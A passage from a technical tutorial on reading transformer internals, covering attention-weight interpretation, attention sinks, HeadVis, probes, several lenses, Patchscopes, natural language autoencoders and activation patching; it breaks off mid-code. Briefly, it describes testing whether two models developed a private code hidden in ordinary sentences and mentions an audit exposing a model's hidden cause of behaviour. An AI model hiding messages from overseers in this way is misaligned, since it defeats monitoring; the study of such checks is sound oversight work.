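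Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the second test. Jain and Wallace had set the weights by hand, separately for each example, without changing the part of the model that computes them, so they had not shown that any trained model would attend that way. Besides, finding a second explanation does not make the first one false.

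Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests of their own:

- **Equal weights.** They trained models that had to weight every word equally. On two news tasks, F1, a score that combines precision and recall, fell by less than 0.01. Attention was hardly needed there, so these tasks could not settle the question. On diabetes, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706.
- **Retraining.** They trained the same model from eight random starting points to see how much attention varies anyway. On hospital notes without diabetes, it varied a lot, which makes the differences that Jain and Wallace found there less surprising.
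- **Reuse.** They gave the attention weights to a simpler model that sees each word on its own. On diabetes, this model scored 0.753 with the original weights and 0.404 with equal weights.
- **A trained adversary.** They trained a whole new model to match the original's predictions while attending to different words. This worked, although the attention moved less far than when Jain and Wallace set it by hand. The new weights were usually poor guides for the simpler model, which scored 0.503 with them on diabetes.

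The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Both found that models can reach the same prediction with quite different attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention explains a prediction depends on whether an explanation only has to be plausible or must also be faithful to what the model computed, and that their results should make researchers cautious about treating attention as a faithful explanation.

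Neither paper tested transformers, where the problem that Jain and Wallace suspected is likely to be worse. A head in layer 9 reads vectors to which nine earlier layers have added information from other positions. If the head attends to "waste", the information it copies may have little to do with that word.

### Large weights on tokens that add little

Attention weights alone don't show how much each token contributes to a head's output, because the head multiplies each weight by a vector, and these vectors can differ in length. Suppose a head puts 0.9 of its attention on a comma and 0.1 on "Mary", and the vectors it copies from them have lengths of 0.1 and 2. The comma then contributes a vector of length 0.09 and "Mary" one of length 0.2, more than twice as long even though "Mary" gets a ninth of the attention.

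BERT's inputs contain separator tokens that mark where a passage ends. Clark and colleagues found that these tokens received over half of the attention in layers 6 to 10. If attention were spread equally over all tokens, the two separators in a 128-token input would together get about 1/64 of it. They suspected that attending to a separator is how a head does nothing. In head 8-10, for example, direct objects attend to their verbs, while words that are not nouns mostly attend to a separator. From layer 5 onwards, the gradients also indicated that changing the attention weights on separators would hardly affect BERT's output.

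Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured the length of the weighted vector instead of the weight alone. By this measure, the separators in BERT contributed little. The more attention they received, the shorter their vectors tended to be, with a rank correlation of −0.69. Common words also had shorter vectors than rarer ones, but a word's frequency had almost no relation to its attention weight, so a study of weights alone would have missed this difference.

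Some researchers exclude special tokens and study only attention between words. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020) warns against drawing conclusions this way if the model uses the special tokens. It also notes that most of the important heads still have no clear interpretation even after accounting for vector length.

### Attention sinks

In models that predict the next word, the first token plays a similar role to BERT's separators. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, noticed this while trying to run models on very long texts. To save memory, they let Llama-2-13B use only the 1,024 most recent tokens. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose to 5,158. When they kept the first four tokens and the 1,020 most recent, perplexity was 5.40. Replacing the first four with line breaks gave 5.60, so their position mattered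 much more than their meaning.

Xiao and colleagues called these tokens attention sinks and traced them to the softmax. A head's weights must sum to one, so the head has to put its attention somewhere even when no token is useful. The first token can serve this purpose because every later token can attend to it. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) supports this explanation. No sinks appeared in models of up to a billion parameters when the softmax was replaced with a function whose weights need not sum to one.

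Sinks can take up most of an attention pattern. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that almost 80% of the attention in Llama 3.1 405B went to the start-of-text marker on a typical prompt. They argue that this helps deep models by limiting the mixing between positions, which would otherwise make the tokens' vectors too similar. They also examined a head in Gemma 7B that attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe and otherwise to the start marker. Apostrophes had the longest value vectors and the start marker had the shortest, so the head makes a large update after an apostrophe and almost none elsewhere.

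Work from 2026 adds direction to the measure. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, define the contribution of token $j$ to the output at position $i$ as

$$c_{ij}=A_{ij}\times\frac{\lVert v_j\rVert}{\lVert o_i\rVert}\times\cos(o_i,v_j),$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the attention weight, $v_j$ is the vector that the head copies from token $j$, and $o_i$ is the attention output. The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. The contributions sum to one, but a token that pushes against the overall output has a negative contribution.

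In Llama-3.1-8B, attention weights alone accounted for 5.5% of the variation in contributions. Leaving out the first token raised this to 45%, and multiplying the weights by the cosine raised it to 83%. Attention weights are therefore a moderate guide to what a head copies from ordinary tokens, but a very poor one when the first token, which acts as an attention sink, is included.

Sink vectors can matter even though they are short. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) reports that they were 3 to 10 times shorter than typical vectors across five open models. Cunningham and Cirone found that sink vectors also tend to point away from the other tokens' vectors, so they may cancel out the small amounts that a head picks up from many irrelevant words. Shrinking the sink's vector towards zero made the model's predictions steadily worse.

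Some sinks do carry information. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) studied vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. In one large model, DINOv2-G, some sinks had vectors less than a fifth of the usual length, which fits the idea of a head doing nothing. Others, mostly in deeper layers, had vectors of normal length and sent nearly the same update to every position. Both kinds appear as the same bright stripe in an attention map.

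Models that handle both images and text differ in the same way. In most of the models studied in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026), image sinks received 29% to 77% of the attention within the image but contributed only 3% to 16% of the output's length. In some layers of Gemma 4, however, the sinks had value vectors of ordinary length, and removing them considerably changed the output's direction. A researcher who sees a stripe should therefore check the length of the value vectors, which the same run can provide.

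### From one prompt to a large body of text

A head's attention pattern on one prompt may not be typical of that head. The general role of head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, known as copy suppression, became clear only when researchers examined the head on ordinary web text. In 2023, Gould, Ong and colleagues described successor heads, which help a model go from "Monday" to "Tuesday" or from one number to the next. On ordinary text, one such head in a Pythia model also had other roles, such as completing acronyms.

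Anthropic's HeadVis is a tool for studying attention heads over a broad range of text. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes how the tool was used on Claude Haiku 3.5. The user starts with a scatter plot in which each point is a head, and chooses what the axes measure, such as the layer or how often the head performs a certain kind of copying. Heads at the extremes are often the easiest to interpret.

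Clicking on a head shows passages from a large dataset, grouped by how strongly the head attends in them. Each token's colour shows the largest attention weight it puts on any other token, and hovering over the token shows where its attention goes. The tool also lists the tokens that the head most often attends from and to. When a server is running, Anthropic's researchers can type in their own text and see the head's attention pattern on it.

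The public release includes the interface and a specification for connecting it to other models, but users have to write the code that runs the model. The release does not support custom text. Anthropic also hosts a demonstration with all the heads of Gemma 3 1B and some from Haiku 3.5.

### Splitting an attention score into feature pairs

An attention pattern says which token a head attends to, but not what about that token attracted it. HeadVis addresses this by splitting the score, the number that goes into the softmax, into contributions from pairs of features. It uses a dictionary of 10 million features trained on the model's activations. Suppose the dictionary describes the stream at the current position as $\sum_a f_a d_a$ and at the attended position as $\sum_b g_b d_b$, where each $d$ is a feature's direction and $f$ and $g$ are how active the features are. If we leave out constants,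 normalisation and whatever the dictionary misses, the score is

$$\frac{(x_iW_Q)\cdot(x_jW_K)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\approx\sum_{a,b} f_a\,g_b\;\frac{(d_aW_Q)\cdot(d_bW_K)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}.$$

The fraction on the right is a virtual weight. It depends only on the head and the two features, so it is the same for every prompt. If the weight is 0.5 and the two features have activations of 2 and 3 on a prompt, the pair adds 3 to the score. HeadVis lists the pairs that add the most. It does the same for the head's output, pairing features at the attended token with the features they produce.

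Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, use a method that needs no dictionary. The researcher picks a property, such as the category of a word, and collects queries $q$ with two keys each. One key, $k_+$, matches the query on that property, and the other, $k_-$, doesn't. Everything else stays the same. The method then computes

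$$\Delta C=\mathbb{E}[q\,k_+^{\top}]-\mathbb{E}[q\,k_-^{\top}].$$

Whatever the two cases have in common cancels out. A singular value decomposition then breaks $\Delta C$ into its main directions, identifying the directions in the queries and keys that the head uses to compare the property.

Lee and colleagues first tried this method on small heads they had trained to match two known properties. It found the right number of dimensions for each property as long as the head had enough dimensions for both. When it had too few, the two properties shared dimensions and the method miscounted them. They then applied the method to Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B. It can only find properties the researcher thinks to test, whereas a dictionary can reveal unexpected ones but may also miss some.

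### Three heads in Claude Haiku 3.5

Luger and colleagues began with induction heads, which continue repeated text. If "Mary Smith" appears and "Mary" appears again later, an induction head attends from the second "Mary" to "Smith" and makes the model more likely to predict "Smith" next. To find these heads, HeadVis has an induction score that measures attention on exact repeats. The heads it found in early layers often copied literally, but some in the middle layers also matched things that were only similar, which the score does not count.

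One of these heads attended from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream" in a poem, although "gleam" had not appeared before. The feature pair that added most to the score combined an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a line break after an "ee" sound. The head predicted the line break it attended to, which is ordinary copying, but its matching was loose. Other heads matched words across languages, opposites, or "aunt" with "uncle".

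The second head came from earlier research, which had found that it helps the model track the length of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. HeadVis revealed two more behaviours. The model splits the year 1776 into the tokens "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second to the first. The head also links the parts of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability".

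To check that these were separate behaviours, Luger and colleagues plotted the head's queries, keys and outputs along the directions in which they varied most. All three plots had a distinct cluster for each behaviour. One head can do several unrelated jobs because it can write to many directions in the residual stream, whereas a single neuron writes to only one. Later components can use these directions to distinguish the results.

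When the researchers tried each year from 1000 to 1999 in the same sentence, this fairly simple head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. The feature pairs had suggested that it handles the whole range, and the examples hadn't indicated a limit either.

Earlier work had found that the third head picks out the correct answer to multiple-choice questions, but none of the passages in which it was most active contained such a question. The plots that had separated the line-width head's behaviours showed a single cloud of points for this head. The common theme in the feature pairs, however, was that the head matched content the model had marked as relevant with places where the model was about to mention it, and then copied that content. It did this in a dialogue between two speakers and in a sentiment classification task, as well as in multiple-choice questions.

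These cases used different features, so the head could have been doing several jobs that only looked alike. Luger and colleagues used virtual weights to see which features the head treats like its "correct answer" feature. They found other features for relevant content, which the head maps close together even though they are almost unrelated to each other in the residual stream. For the line-width head, the features closest to a year feature were all about years. Their best guess is that the answer-selection head has one broad job, but they are not sure, partly because they could not describe the job precisely enough to test it on every example.

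### A head that attends to the odd one out

The fourth head attends mostly between places, people and sports teams. At first Luger and colleagues could not see the logic, because the head attended to the basketball player Jason Kidd from "Knicks" but not from "Nets", the team he is best known for. They then typed in their own sentences and found that it attended from "Madrid" to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, and not to Modrić, who did. From "Europe", it attended to Zambia, the only listed country outside Europe.

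One test used 185 generated sentences, each saying that five cities are all in a certain country when one of them is not. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities. This pattern was named same-set suppression.

The head's query vector for a country and its key vectors for that country's cities had an average cosine of −0.47, which lowers the attention score. For cities elsewhere, the average was about 0.01. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities have a slightly positive cosine, 0.17, so the head's weights reverse the sign.

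On ordinary text, the behaviour was harder to recognise. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the "a" in "we've had a real laugh". The pair of features that contributed most to the score was a feature for Ivory Coast and a feature for Zambia. When the researchers changed "Ivory Coast" to "Zambia", the attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. When they used Zambia's capital, Lusaka, it fell to 0.10. This fits same-set suppression, but the median for the other 51 African countries was also low, at 0.27, so much of the fall came from removing Ivory Coast and only the rest was specific to Zambia.

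HeadVis can rank all heads by how strongly they attend between two chosen tokens. The researchers used this ranking to find out what "a" had to do with Zambia. They found an earlier head that attends from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian charity, and writes Zambian features into the stream at "a". The later head was responding to those features, which can't be guessed from the word itself. Jain and Wallace had suspected this problem in recurrent networks, and here it occurs in a much larger model. Luger and colleagues think same-set suppression is only part of what the later head does, since many of its passages do not clearly fit.

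### When attention looks the same but the outcome differs

The Haiku studies suggest that watching a head is a good way to form hypotheses, and that varying the text is a good way to test hypotheses about where the head attends. Knowing where a head attends is not enough to know what the model does with the result. Head 10.7, for example, attends to "Mary" much as the name-copying heads do, but lowers that name's score.

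*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) similarly found that average attention did not indicate whether a model would obey an instruction not to say a certain word. In the cases where failure was most common, the forbidden word received about 1.1% of the attention when the model failed and 1.2% when it succeeded. The words "Do not" received 0.6% either way. These figures are averages over heads, so they could hide a difference in one or two heads.

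Examining one pair of tokens at a time also hides competition between tokens. A head could attend to a name if there is one and otherwise to the start of the text, just by giving names higher scores. Luger and colleagues point out that their method, which works this way, would miss such a rule. They also suspect that some behaviours are spread over several heads and couldn't be understood by looking at any one of them, though they know of no confirmed case in a real language model.

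An attention pattern also can't establish that the model depends on the head. A head may track direct objects with 87% accuracy even though later layers don't use its output, or another head supplies the same information. To test whether the model depends on the head, a researcher has to change the head's output and measure the effect on the prediction.

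## Reading information out of a chosen layer and token position

An attention pattern shows where a head reads from, but the information the head moves is a vector (a list of numbers), and so is the residual stream. Researchers can translate these vectors into labels with probes, ranked lists of words with lenses, and whole sentences with some newer methods.

### Training a probe

A probe is a small classifier that takes an activation as its input and predicts some property of the text. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether GPT-2 small registers that a name has appeared before. They could run the model on a few thousand prompts, save the residual stream after layer 5 at each name, label each vector "first mention" or "repeat", and fit a logistic regression to most of the data:

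$$P(\text{repeat}\mid x)=\sigma(x\cdot w+b)$$

Here $x$ is the saved activation, $w$ is a learned vector of 768 numbers, $b$ is a learned constant, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The probe's accuracy on the remaining prompts indicates how easily the property can be read at that site. Training and testing a probe at every layer shows roughly where the information becomes available.

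Barez and colleagues place the peak of this work between 2016 and 2019, when researchers found they could extract many properties from a layer's activations, including parts of speech and semantic roles. But a probe's high accuracy doesn't prove that the model computed the property. Most words are nearly always the same part of speech, so a probe that can identify a word from its vector can memorise the word's label.

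In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to measure how much a probe can memorise. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. No language model could have learned these labels in advance, so a probe can do well only by memorising them. They then defined

$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

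Suppose a large probe tags 97% of words correctly and scores 93% on the control task, while a linear probe scores 96% and 70%. The linear probe's selectivity is 26 points and the large probe's is 4, so the linear probe is better evidence about the activations despite being less accurate. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. In ELMo, an older language model, Hewitt and Liang got slightly higher part-of-speech accuracy from the first layer than from the second, but probes on the second layer were considerably more selective.

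Control tasks only detect whether a probe has memorised words. In the Mary-and-John prompts, the repeated name always comes late in the sentence, and the residual stream contains information about position. A probe could score perfectly by learning which names come late instead of which are repeated. It would still have high selectivity, because position doesn't help it predict the control task's random labels. To rule this out, the researcher needs prompts with a new name in the later position.

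Even when a probe finds the right property, the model may not use it. The residual stream carries a lot of information about each token, perhaps including the first letter of "John", which has no bearing on who gets the drink. Later components read the stream through their own weight matrices, and an attention head's matrices keep only 64 of the 768 dimensions. The probe's training fits $w$ to separate the labels, whether or not any later component reads in that direction. A researcher can test whether the model uses the property by changing the activation along $w$ and measuring the effect on the output.

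### The logit lens on the Mary-and-John prompt

A lens needs no labels because it translates the activation into the model's own vocabulary. The simplest is the logit lens, which according to *LogitLens4LLMs* (2025) dates from 2020. It takes the residual stream $x_\ell$ after layer $\ell$ and skips straight to the model's last step:

$$p_\ell=\operatorname{softmax}\big(\operatorname{norm}(x_\ell)\,W_U\big)$$

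Here $\operatorname{norm}$ is the final normalisation and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. The result is the prediction the model would make if it had no layers after the chosen one.

Apart from the rescaling, this amounts to stopping the sum of head and MLP outputs partway. The TransformerLens tutorial applied the idea to the Mary-and-John task, tracking the logit difference at the final "to":

- Before layer 7, the difference was close to zero, so the lens hardly favoured either name.
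- The attention block in layer 9 supplied almost all of the difference. This layer contains 9.6 and 9.9, two of the main heads that copy "Mary".
- In the last two layers, the difference shrank. These layers contain the suppressing heads, 10.7 and 11.10.

The logit lens is much less useful at the second "John", where it lists guesses for the next word, such as "gave". Wang and colleagues found that this position also carries the signal that the name is a repeat. The lens can't display that signal well because it isn't a guess about the next word.

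Early layers are hard to read at any position, partly because the model may not have formed a guess while it is still processing the meaning of the input. Training also fitted the unembedding matrix to the last layer's output, and earlier layers may represent the same information along different directions. Oliver's Notes' *Logit Lens & Tuned Lens* describes how the decoded words usually progress from common or locally plausible ones in early layers, through partial guesses, to the word the model finally produces.

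The tuned lens corrects for the second problem. The *Tuned Lens* documentation explains that representations may be rotated, shifted or stretched between layers, so the method learns a translator for each layer:

$$p_\ell=\operatorname{softmax}\big(\operatorname{norm}(x_\ell A_\ell+b_\ell)\,W_U\big)$$

For GPT-2 small, the matrix $A_\ell$ and the vector $b_\ell$ together contain 590,592 numbers per layer. Training adjusts them to minimise the difference between the lens's predicted probability distribution and the model's final one, measured by KL divergence. This needs no human labels because the model's final prediction is the target.

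But a translator trained to predict the final output will use any clue that correlates with it, even one that the model's later layers don't use. This training also does little to make the translator show intermediate steps. To complete "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", a model might first identify Japan and then its capital. A tuned lens is trained to predict the final output, "Tokyo", at every layer, so it may never show "Japan".

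### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, lists the words that an activation tends to make the model output, next or later in the text. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

Suppose we slightly increase one number in the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and let the rest of the model run. The final residual stream changes a little at that token and at later ones. The ratio of the change at the end to the change we made is a derivative. In GPT-2 small there are 768 numbers at each end, so the derivatives between one token and another form a 768-by-768 matrix, called a Jacobian. The J-lens averages these matrices:

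$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}_{\text{prompt},\,t,\,t'\ge t}\left[\frac{\partial x_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial x_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $t$ is the token where the change is made and $t'$ is that token or any later one. Gurnee and colleagues averaged over 1,000 prompts resembling the text that models are trained on. To read an activation, they multiply it by the matrix and then apply the usual last step:

$$p_\ell=\operatorname{softmax}\big(\operatorname{norm}(x_\ell J_\ell)\,W_U\big)$$

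If $J_\ell$ left every vector unchanged, this method would be the logit lens. $J_\ell$ is used where the tuned lens uses $A_\ell$, but it is obtained by measuring how the model responds to small changes, whereas $A_\ell$ is fitted to the model's final predictions.

The averaging separates an activation's general meaning from its effect on a particular prompt. Suppose an activation represents Mars. On a prompt about the colours of planets, increasing it might make "red" more likely. If it raises the score of "red" by 1 on 10 of the 1,000 prompts, its average effect on "red" is 0.01. If it raises the score of "Mars" by 0.2 on 500 prompts, its average effect on "Mars" is 0.1. The lens would therefore rank "Mars" first, even on the prompt where the activation's main effect is to make "red" more likely.

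In one example, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. It counted to five. In the middle layers, the J-lens also listed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer, along with words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness". In the last few layers, the list switched to the word the model was about to write.

The readings were mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model. The basic lens is also limited to concepts that correspond to a single token, although the researchers describe extensions for longer phrases.

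Outside tests have given mixed results. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic requested, replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B and judged the J-lens limited but better than the logit lens. But *J-Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2* found that the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested. At the first nine, it ranked the correct answer between 405th and 12,717th. The GPT-2 test used at most 150 text sequences, far fewer than Anthropic's 1,000, but increasing the number from 30 to 150 made almost no difference. Model size may be part of the explanation, so the logit lens is also worth trying on small models.

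### From the J-lens to the J++ lens

The J-lens may be noisy in early layers either because those layers contain nothing that the model could put into words, or because the J-lens fails to read it. *R-Lens: Making J-Lens More Faithful on Early Layers* found evidence for the second explanation. The J-lens computes the derivatives for an early layer by working backwards through almost the whole network, and errors build up along the way. The R-lens changes a few steps of this backward calculation, for example by treating the factor in each normalisation step as a constant.

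On the sushi prompt, the R-lens showed "Japan" at the word "sushi" from layer 2, while the J-lens didn't show it until layer 14. On the misspelling "aganst", the R-lens ranked "against" first at layer 4, while the J-lens never showed it. In tests on several models, the R-lens did no better than the J-lens on the smallest ones, but its advantage grew with model size. Removing the R-lens direction for an intermediate word such as "Japan" usually reduced accuracy more than removing the J-lens direction, which suggests that the R-lens's better readings reflect information the model uses.

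The same work used probes to estimate the earliest layer at which a lens could succeed. The researchers trained linear probes to distinguish between ten items of one kind, such as ten famous athletes, and recorded the first layer at which accuracy reached 99%. The R-lens came closer to this limit than the J-lens did. For landmarks, the R-lens succeeded earlier than the probes, so the limit is only a rough guide.

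The J++ lens builds on the R-lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that the J-lens gives every token position in its sample equal weight, although some positions produce very noisy derivatives. The J++ lens sorts the activations at each layer into clusters and computes a separate Jacobian for each cluster. It then combines them:

$$J^{++}_\ell=\sum_c w_c\,J_{\ell,c}$$

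The weights $w_c$ are learned, and in practice they mostly remove clusters that give poor readings. If each weight were the cluster's share of the sample, the formula would give the ordinary average. The J++ lens also uses the R-lens's backward calculation and filters spurious words out of the results. It is still one matrix per layer, so it can replace the J-lens without other changes.

In Ayonrinde and Lindsey's tests, the J++ lens revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens. Anthropic describes the results in these updates as preliminary. It would be useful to know how much of the gain comes from the filter, which could raise the score even if the matrix is no better. If "Japan" is 14th on a list and six of the words above it are junk, removing them moves "Japan" up to eighth, which turns a failure into a success on a test that counts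 only the top ten words.

These are only some of the available lenses. *The logit lens zoo* (mischief, 2026) surveys the whole family and recommends WorkspaceBench, a benchmark for lenses that aim to read a model's intermediate reasoning.

### Asking a model about an activation

A list of words doesn't show how they are related, so "doctor", "nurse" and "question" could describe many different situations. Patchscopes can get a fuller answer by copying an activation into a second prompt that leads a model to describe it.

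In *Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?*, Hussein, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2024) used this method to find out when a 40-layer model recognises "Diana, Princess of Wales". They saved the activation at "Wales" after each layer. Their second prompt listed three names with descriptions, such as "Leonardo DiCaprio: American actor", and ended with a placeholder, "x". They replaced the activation at "x" in the first layer with one of the saved activations, and the model continued with a description. Another language model scored how closely the description matched Wikipedia's description of Diana.

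The model generally identified people and places before layer 20. It seemed to build up a name by adding its tokens in reverse order, so a reading from a very early layer at "Wales" may describe only the country. The choice of layer therefore determines whether the answer is about one word or the whole name.

A researcher can also use the second prompt to request a specific fact. If the researcher copies an activation for Spain into a prompt about the largest city in "x", the model should output "Madrid". This shows that the activation identifies Spain, but not that it contains "Madrid", because the model could retrieve the city from its own weights when it runs the second prompt.

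Hussein and colleagues compared Patchscopes with probes on eight tasks. Patchscopes was more accurate in early layers on seven of them, while probes did better in some later layers on four. However, the scoring favored Patchscopes, because a reading counted as correct if the answer appeared anywhere in the first 20 outputs for any choice of target layer, while a probe makes only one prediction.

Hussein and colleagues suggest starting with a target layer that matches the source layer, or an earlier one when the aim is a free description. They also recommend putting the placeholder late in the prompt, so its original meaning is less likely to influence the answer. If the answer makes no sense, the cause could be the activation, the second prompt or the target model. Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, suggests repeating the query with several target models.

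LatentQA, from Pan and colleagues, trains a model to answer questions about activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of its training data. A user asks a chatbot for a logical paradox involving quantum mechanics, so the researchers know what the chatbot will discuss. They save activations from the conversation, pair them with a question about how the chatbot engages the user and the correct answer, and fine-tune the reading model to answer from the activations.

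This requires examples where the researchers already know what the activations should contain, and the model must then generalise to cases where they don't. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own question-answering models on this dataset, simple rewordings of the questions changed test scores by up to 10%. The models also invented answers. Asked about a response on bypassing electronic locks, one gave an irrelevant explanation about memorable brand names. These models were trained with a basic method on a single dataset, so more varied training might reduce the problem. But any question gives the model a hint. If a researcher asks whether the user is Russian, the model can give a plausible answer without relying on the activation.

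### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder describes an activation without being asked a specific question. Anthropic introduced the method in May 2026. It uses two language models, both starting as copies of the model under study:

1. The verbaliser receives a prompt asking it to describe an activation. A placeholder in the prompt marks where the activation goes, and the researchers insert it there after rescaling it. The verbaliser then writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
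2. The reconstructor has only the layers up to the one that produced the activation. It reads the description, and a learned linear map turns its own activation at the last token into an estimate of the original.

If the estimate is close to the original, the description must have preserved much of the information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure this by the fraction of variance explained:

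$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

Here $h$ is the original activation, $\hat h$ is the estimate and $\bar h$ is the average activation. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the estimate is no better than always guessing the average.

The reconstructor learns by regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for descriptions that lead to smaller reconstruction errors. Neither model needs training data that labels activations with their meanings.

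This reward does not require the descriptions to be true or even readable. In early experiments, some runs produced garbled text even as the reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore first train both models on text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. They also penalise the verbaliser for drifting too far during reinforcement learning. The finished autoencoders reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. The summaries may have introduced biases, since the prompt asked Opus to imagine what a language model would be thinking about.

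The two models could still have developed a private code hidden in ordinary sentences. To check, the researchers paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. These changes made reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the text's ordinary meaning.

### How accurate the descriptions are

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the descriptions on five tasks where they knew what information the activations should contain. Scores improved during training for all three Claude models tested, but sometimes only slightly. On a classification task, the Opus 4.6 autoencoder's score rose from 83% to 86%. A language model that could read the original text would probably do well on all five tasks, so they are better for comparing autoencoders than for showing that autoencoders beat simpler methods.

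The descriptions also contained many false statements about the text, and further training did not make them less frequent. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser wrongly described the text as mentioning the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", a real set of royal annals. Statements about broad themes were more often correct than names or quotations, and even false statements usually related to the passage.

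The training signal may help explain why false details remain in the descriptions. When the researchers deleted single statements, removing true ones damaged the reconstruction most, but removing a false statement on the right topic did more damage than removing an unrelated one. Naming the wrong Korean chronicle, for example, can still bring the reconstruction closer to the original activation. These were average trends, too noisy to show whether a particular statement was true.

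Repetition was a more practical guide, because statements that recurred in the descriptions of several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers therefore look for repeated themes and give little weight to a detail that appears once.

All of these checks concern statements about the text, which a person can compare with the original. Statements about what the model believes or intends are harder to verify. *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders* argues that a description can also be wrong about the text and still be right about the model's computation. If a verbaliser mentions dogs when the text is a baking recipe, it is probably inventing them, but the model could conceivably be representing dogs. The verbaliser is also a full language model, so it has much more capacity than a linear probe or lens to infer things that the activation doesn't contain.

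Each autoencoder is trained on one layer, and the choice of layer can determine what information it recovers. In one safety audit, the output of an autoencoder trained on a layer just before the middle of the model mentioned the hidden cause of the model's behaviour, while the output of others trained two-thirds of the way through did not.

### Comparing the methods

The entries under "Best layers" are rough guides, because the best layer also depends on the model and on the information being sought.

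| Method | Training needed | Best layers | Typical error | What confirms a reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | A classifier and labelled examples | Varies by property | Finds information the model doesn't use, or a correlated property | High selectivity, success on prompts that break the correlation, and an effect when the activation is changed |
| Logit lens | None | Late | Misses information stored along other directions | Agreement with the heads' measured contributions |
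| Tuned lens | One translator per layer | Middle to late | Predicts the final answer from clues the model ignores | A matching effect when the activation is changed |
| J-lens | None, but needs derivatives over many prompts | Middle | Noise in early layers; misses concepts longer than one token | Swapping one word's direction for another's changes the answer to match |
| J++ lens | As for the J-lens, plus learned cluster weights | Middle, with better early readings | May still miss longer concepts | As for the J-lens |
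| Patchscopes | None, but needs a suitable second prompt | Early to middle | The reading model adds its own knowledge | The same answer from several prompts and target models |
| LatentQA | Fine-tuning on questions with known answers | Those used in training | Follows hints in the question | The same answer when the question is reworded |
| Natural language autoencoder | Two copies of the model | The one used in training | Invents specific details | Repetition across tokens, and a matching effect when an edited description is turned back into an activation |

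The compute a method needs also affects which sites a researcher can examine. The Mary-and-John prompt has 15 tokens and GPT-2 small has 12 layers, which gives 180 combinations of layer and position. A fitted lens can read all of them from a single run of the model, using a few matrix multiplications for each. A natural language autoencoder generates about 500 tokens per activation, so reading one layer of a 10,000-token transcript would mean generating about 5 million tokens. For long texts, it makes sense to use a lens first to find interesting positions, then use the autoencoder to describe those positions and a few neighbouring tokens. The lens may miss some positions, so it is also worth sampling a few that looked uninteresting.

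## Changing a chosen component and measuring the effect

A researcher can test whether the model uses the information at a site by changing the activation there, running the rest of the network, and measuring how much the output changes. The most common method is activation patching, which copies an activation from one run into another.

### Patching one site on the Mary-and-John prompt

Activation patching needs two prompts with the same number of tokens but different answers. The clean prompt, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", has the answer "Mary". Changing the second "John" to "Mary" gives a corrupted prompt whose answer is "John". The researcher then runs the model three times:

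1. Run the clean prompt and save the activations. Suppose the logit difference, "Mary" minus "John", is 3.5.
2. Run the corrupted prompt. The model now prefers "John", and the logit difference is −3.5.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace the activation at one site with the saved one. Suppose the logit difference is now 1.4.

The normalised score measures how much of the gap the patch closed:

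$$\text{score}=\frac{L(\text{patched})-L(\text{corrupted})}{L(\text{clean})-L(\text{corrupted})}=\frac{1.4-(-3.5)}{3.5-(-3.5)}=0.70$$

This site carries enough of the difference between the prompts to move the answer 70% of the way back. The scores of different sites can add up to more than 1 because the same information passes through several sites in turn, so they are not shares of a total. A site that shifts the output away from the right answer gets a negative score.

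### From one site to a map

To find out where the information travels, the researcher repeats the third run for every layer and token position. With the `model` from the earlier TransformerLens example, and with `mary` and `john` as the token numbers of the two names, the sweep looks like this:

```python
_, clean = model.run_with_cache(clean_prompt)
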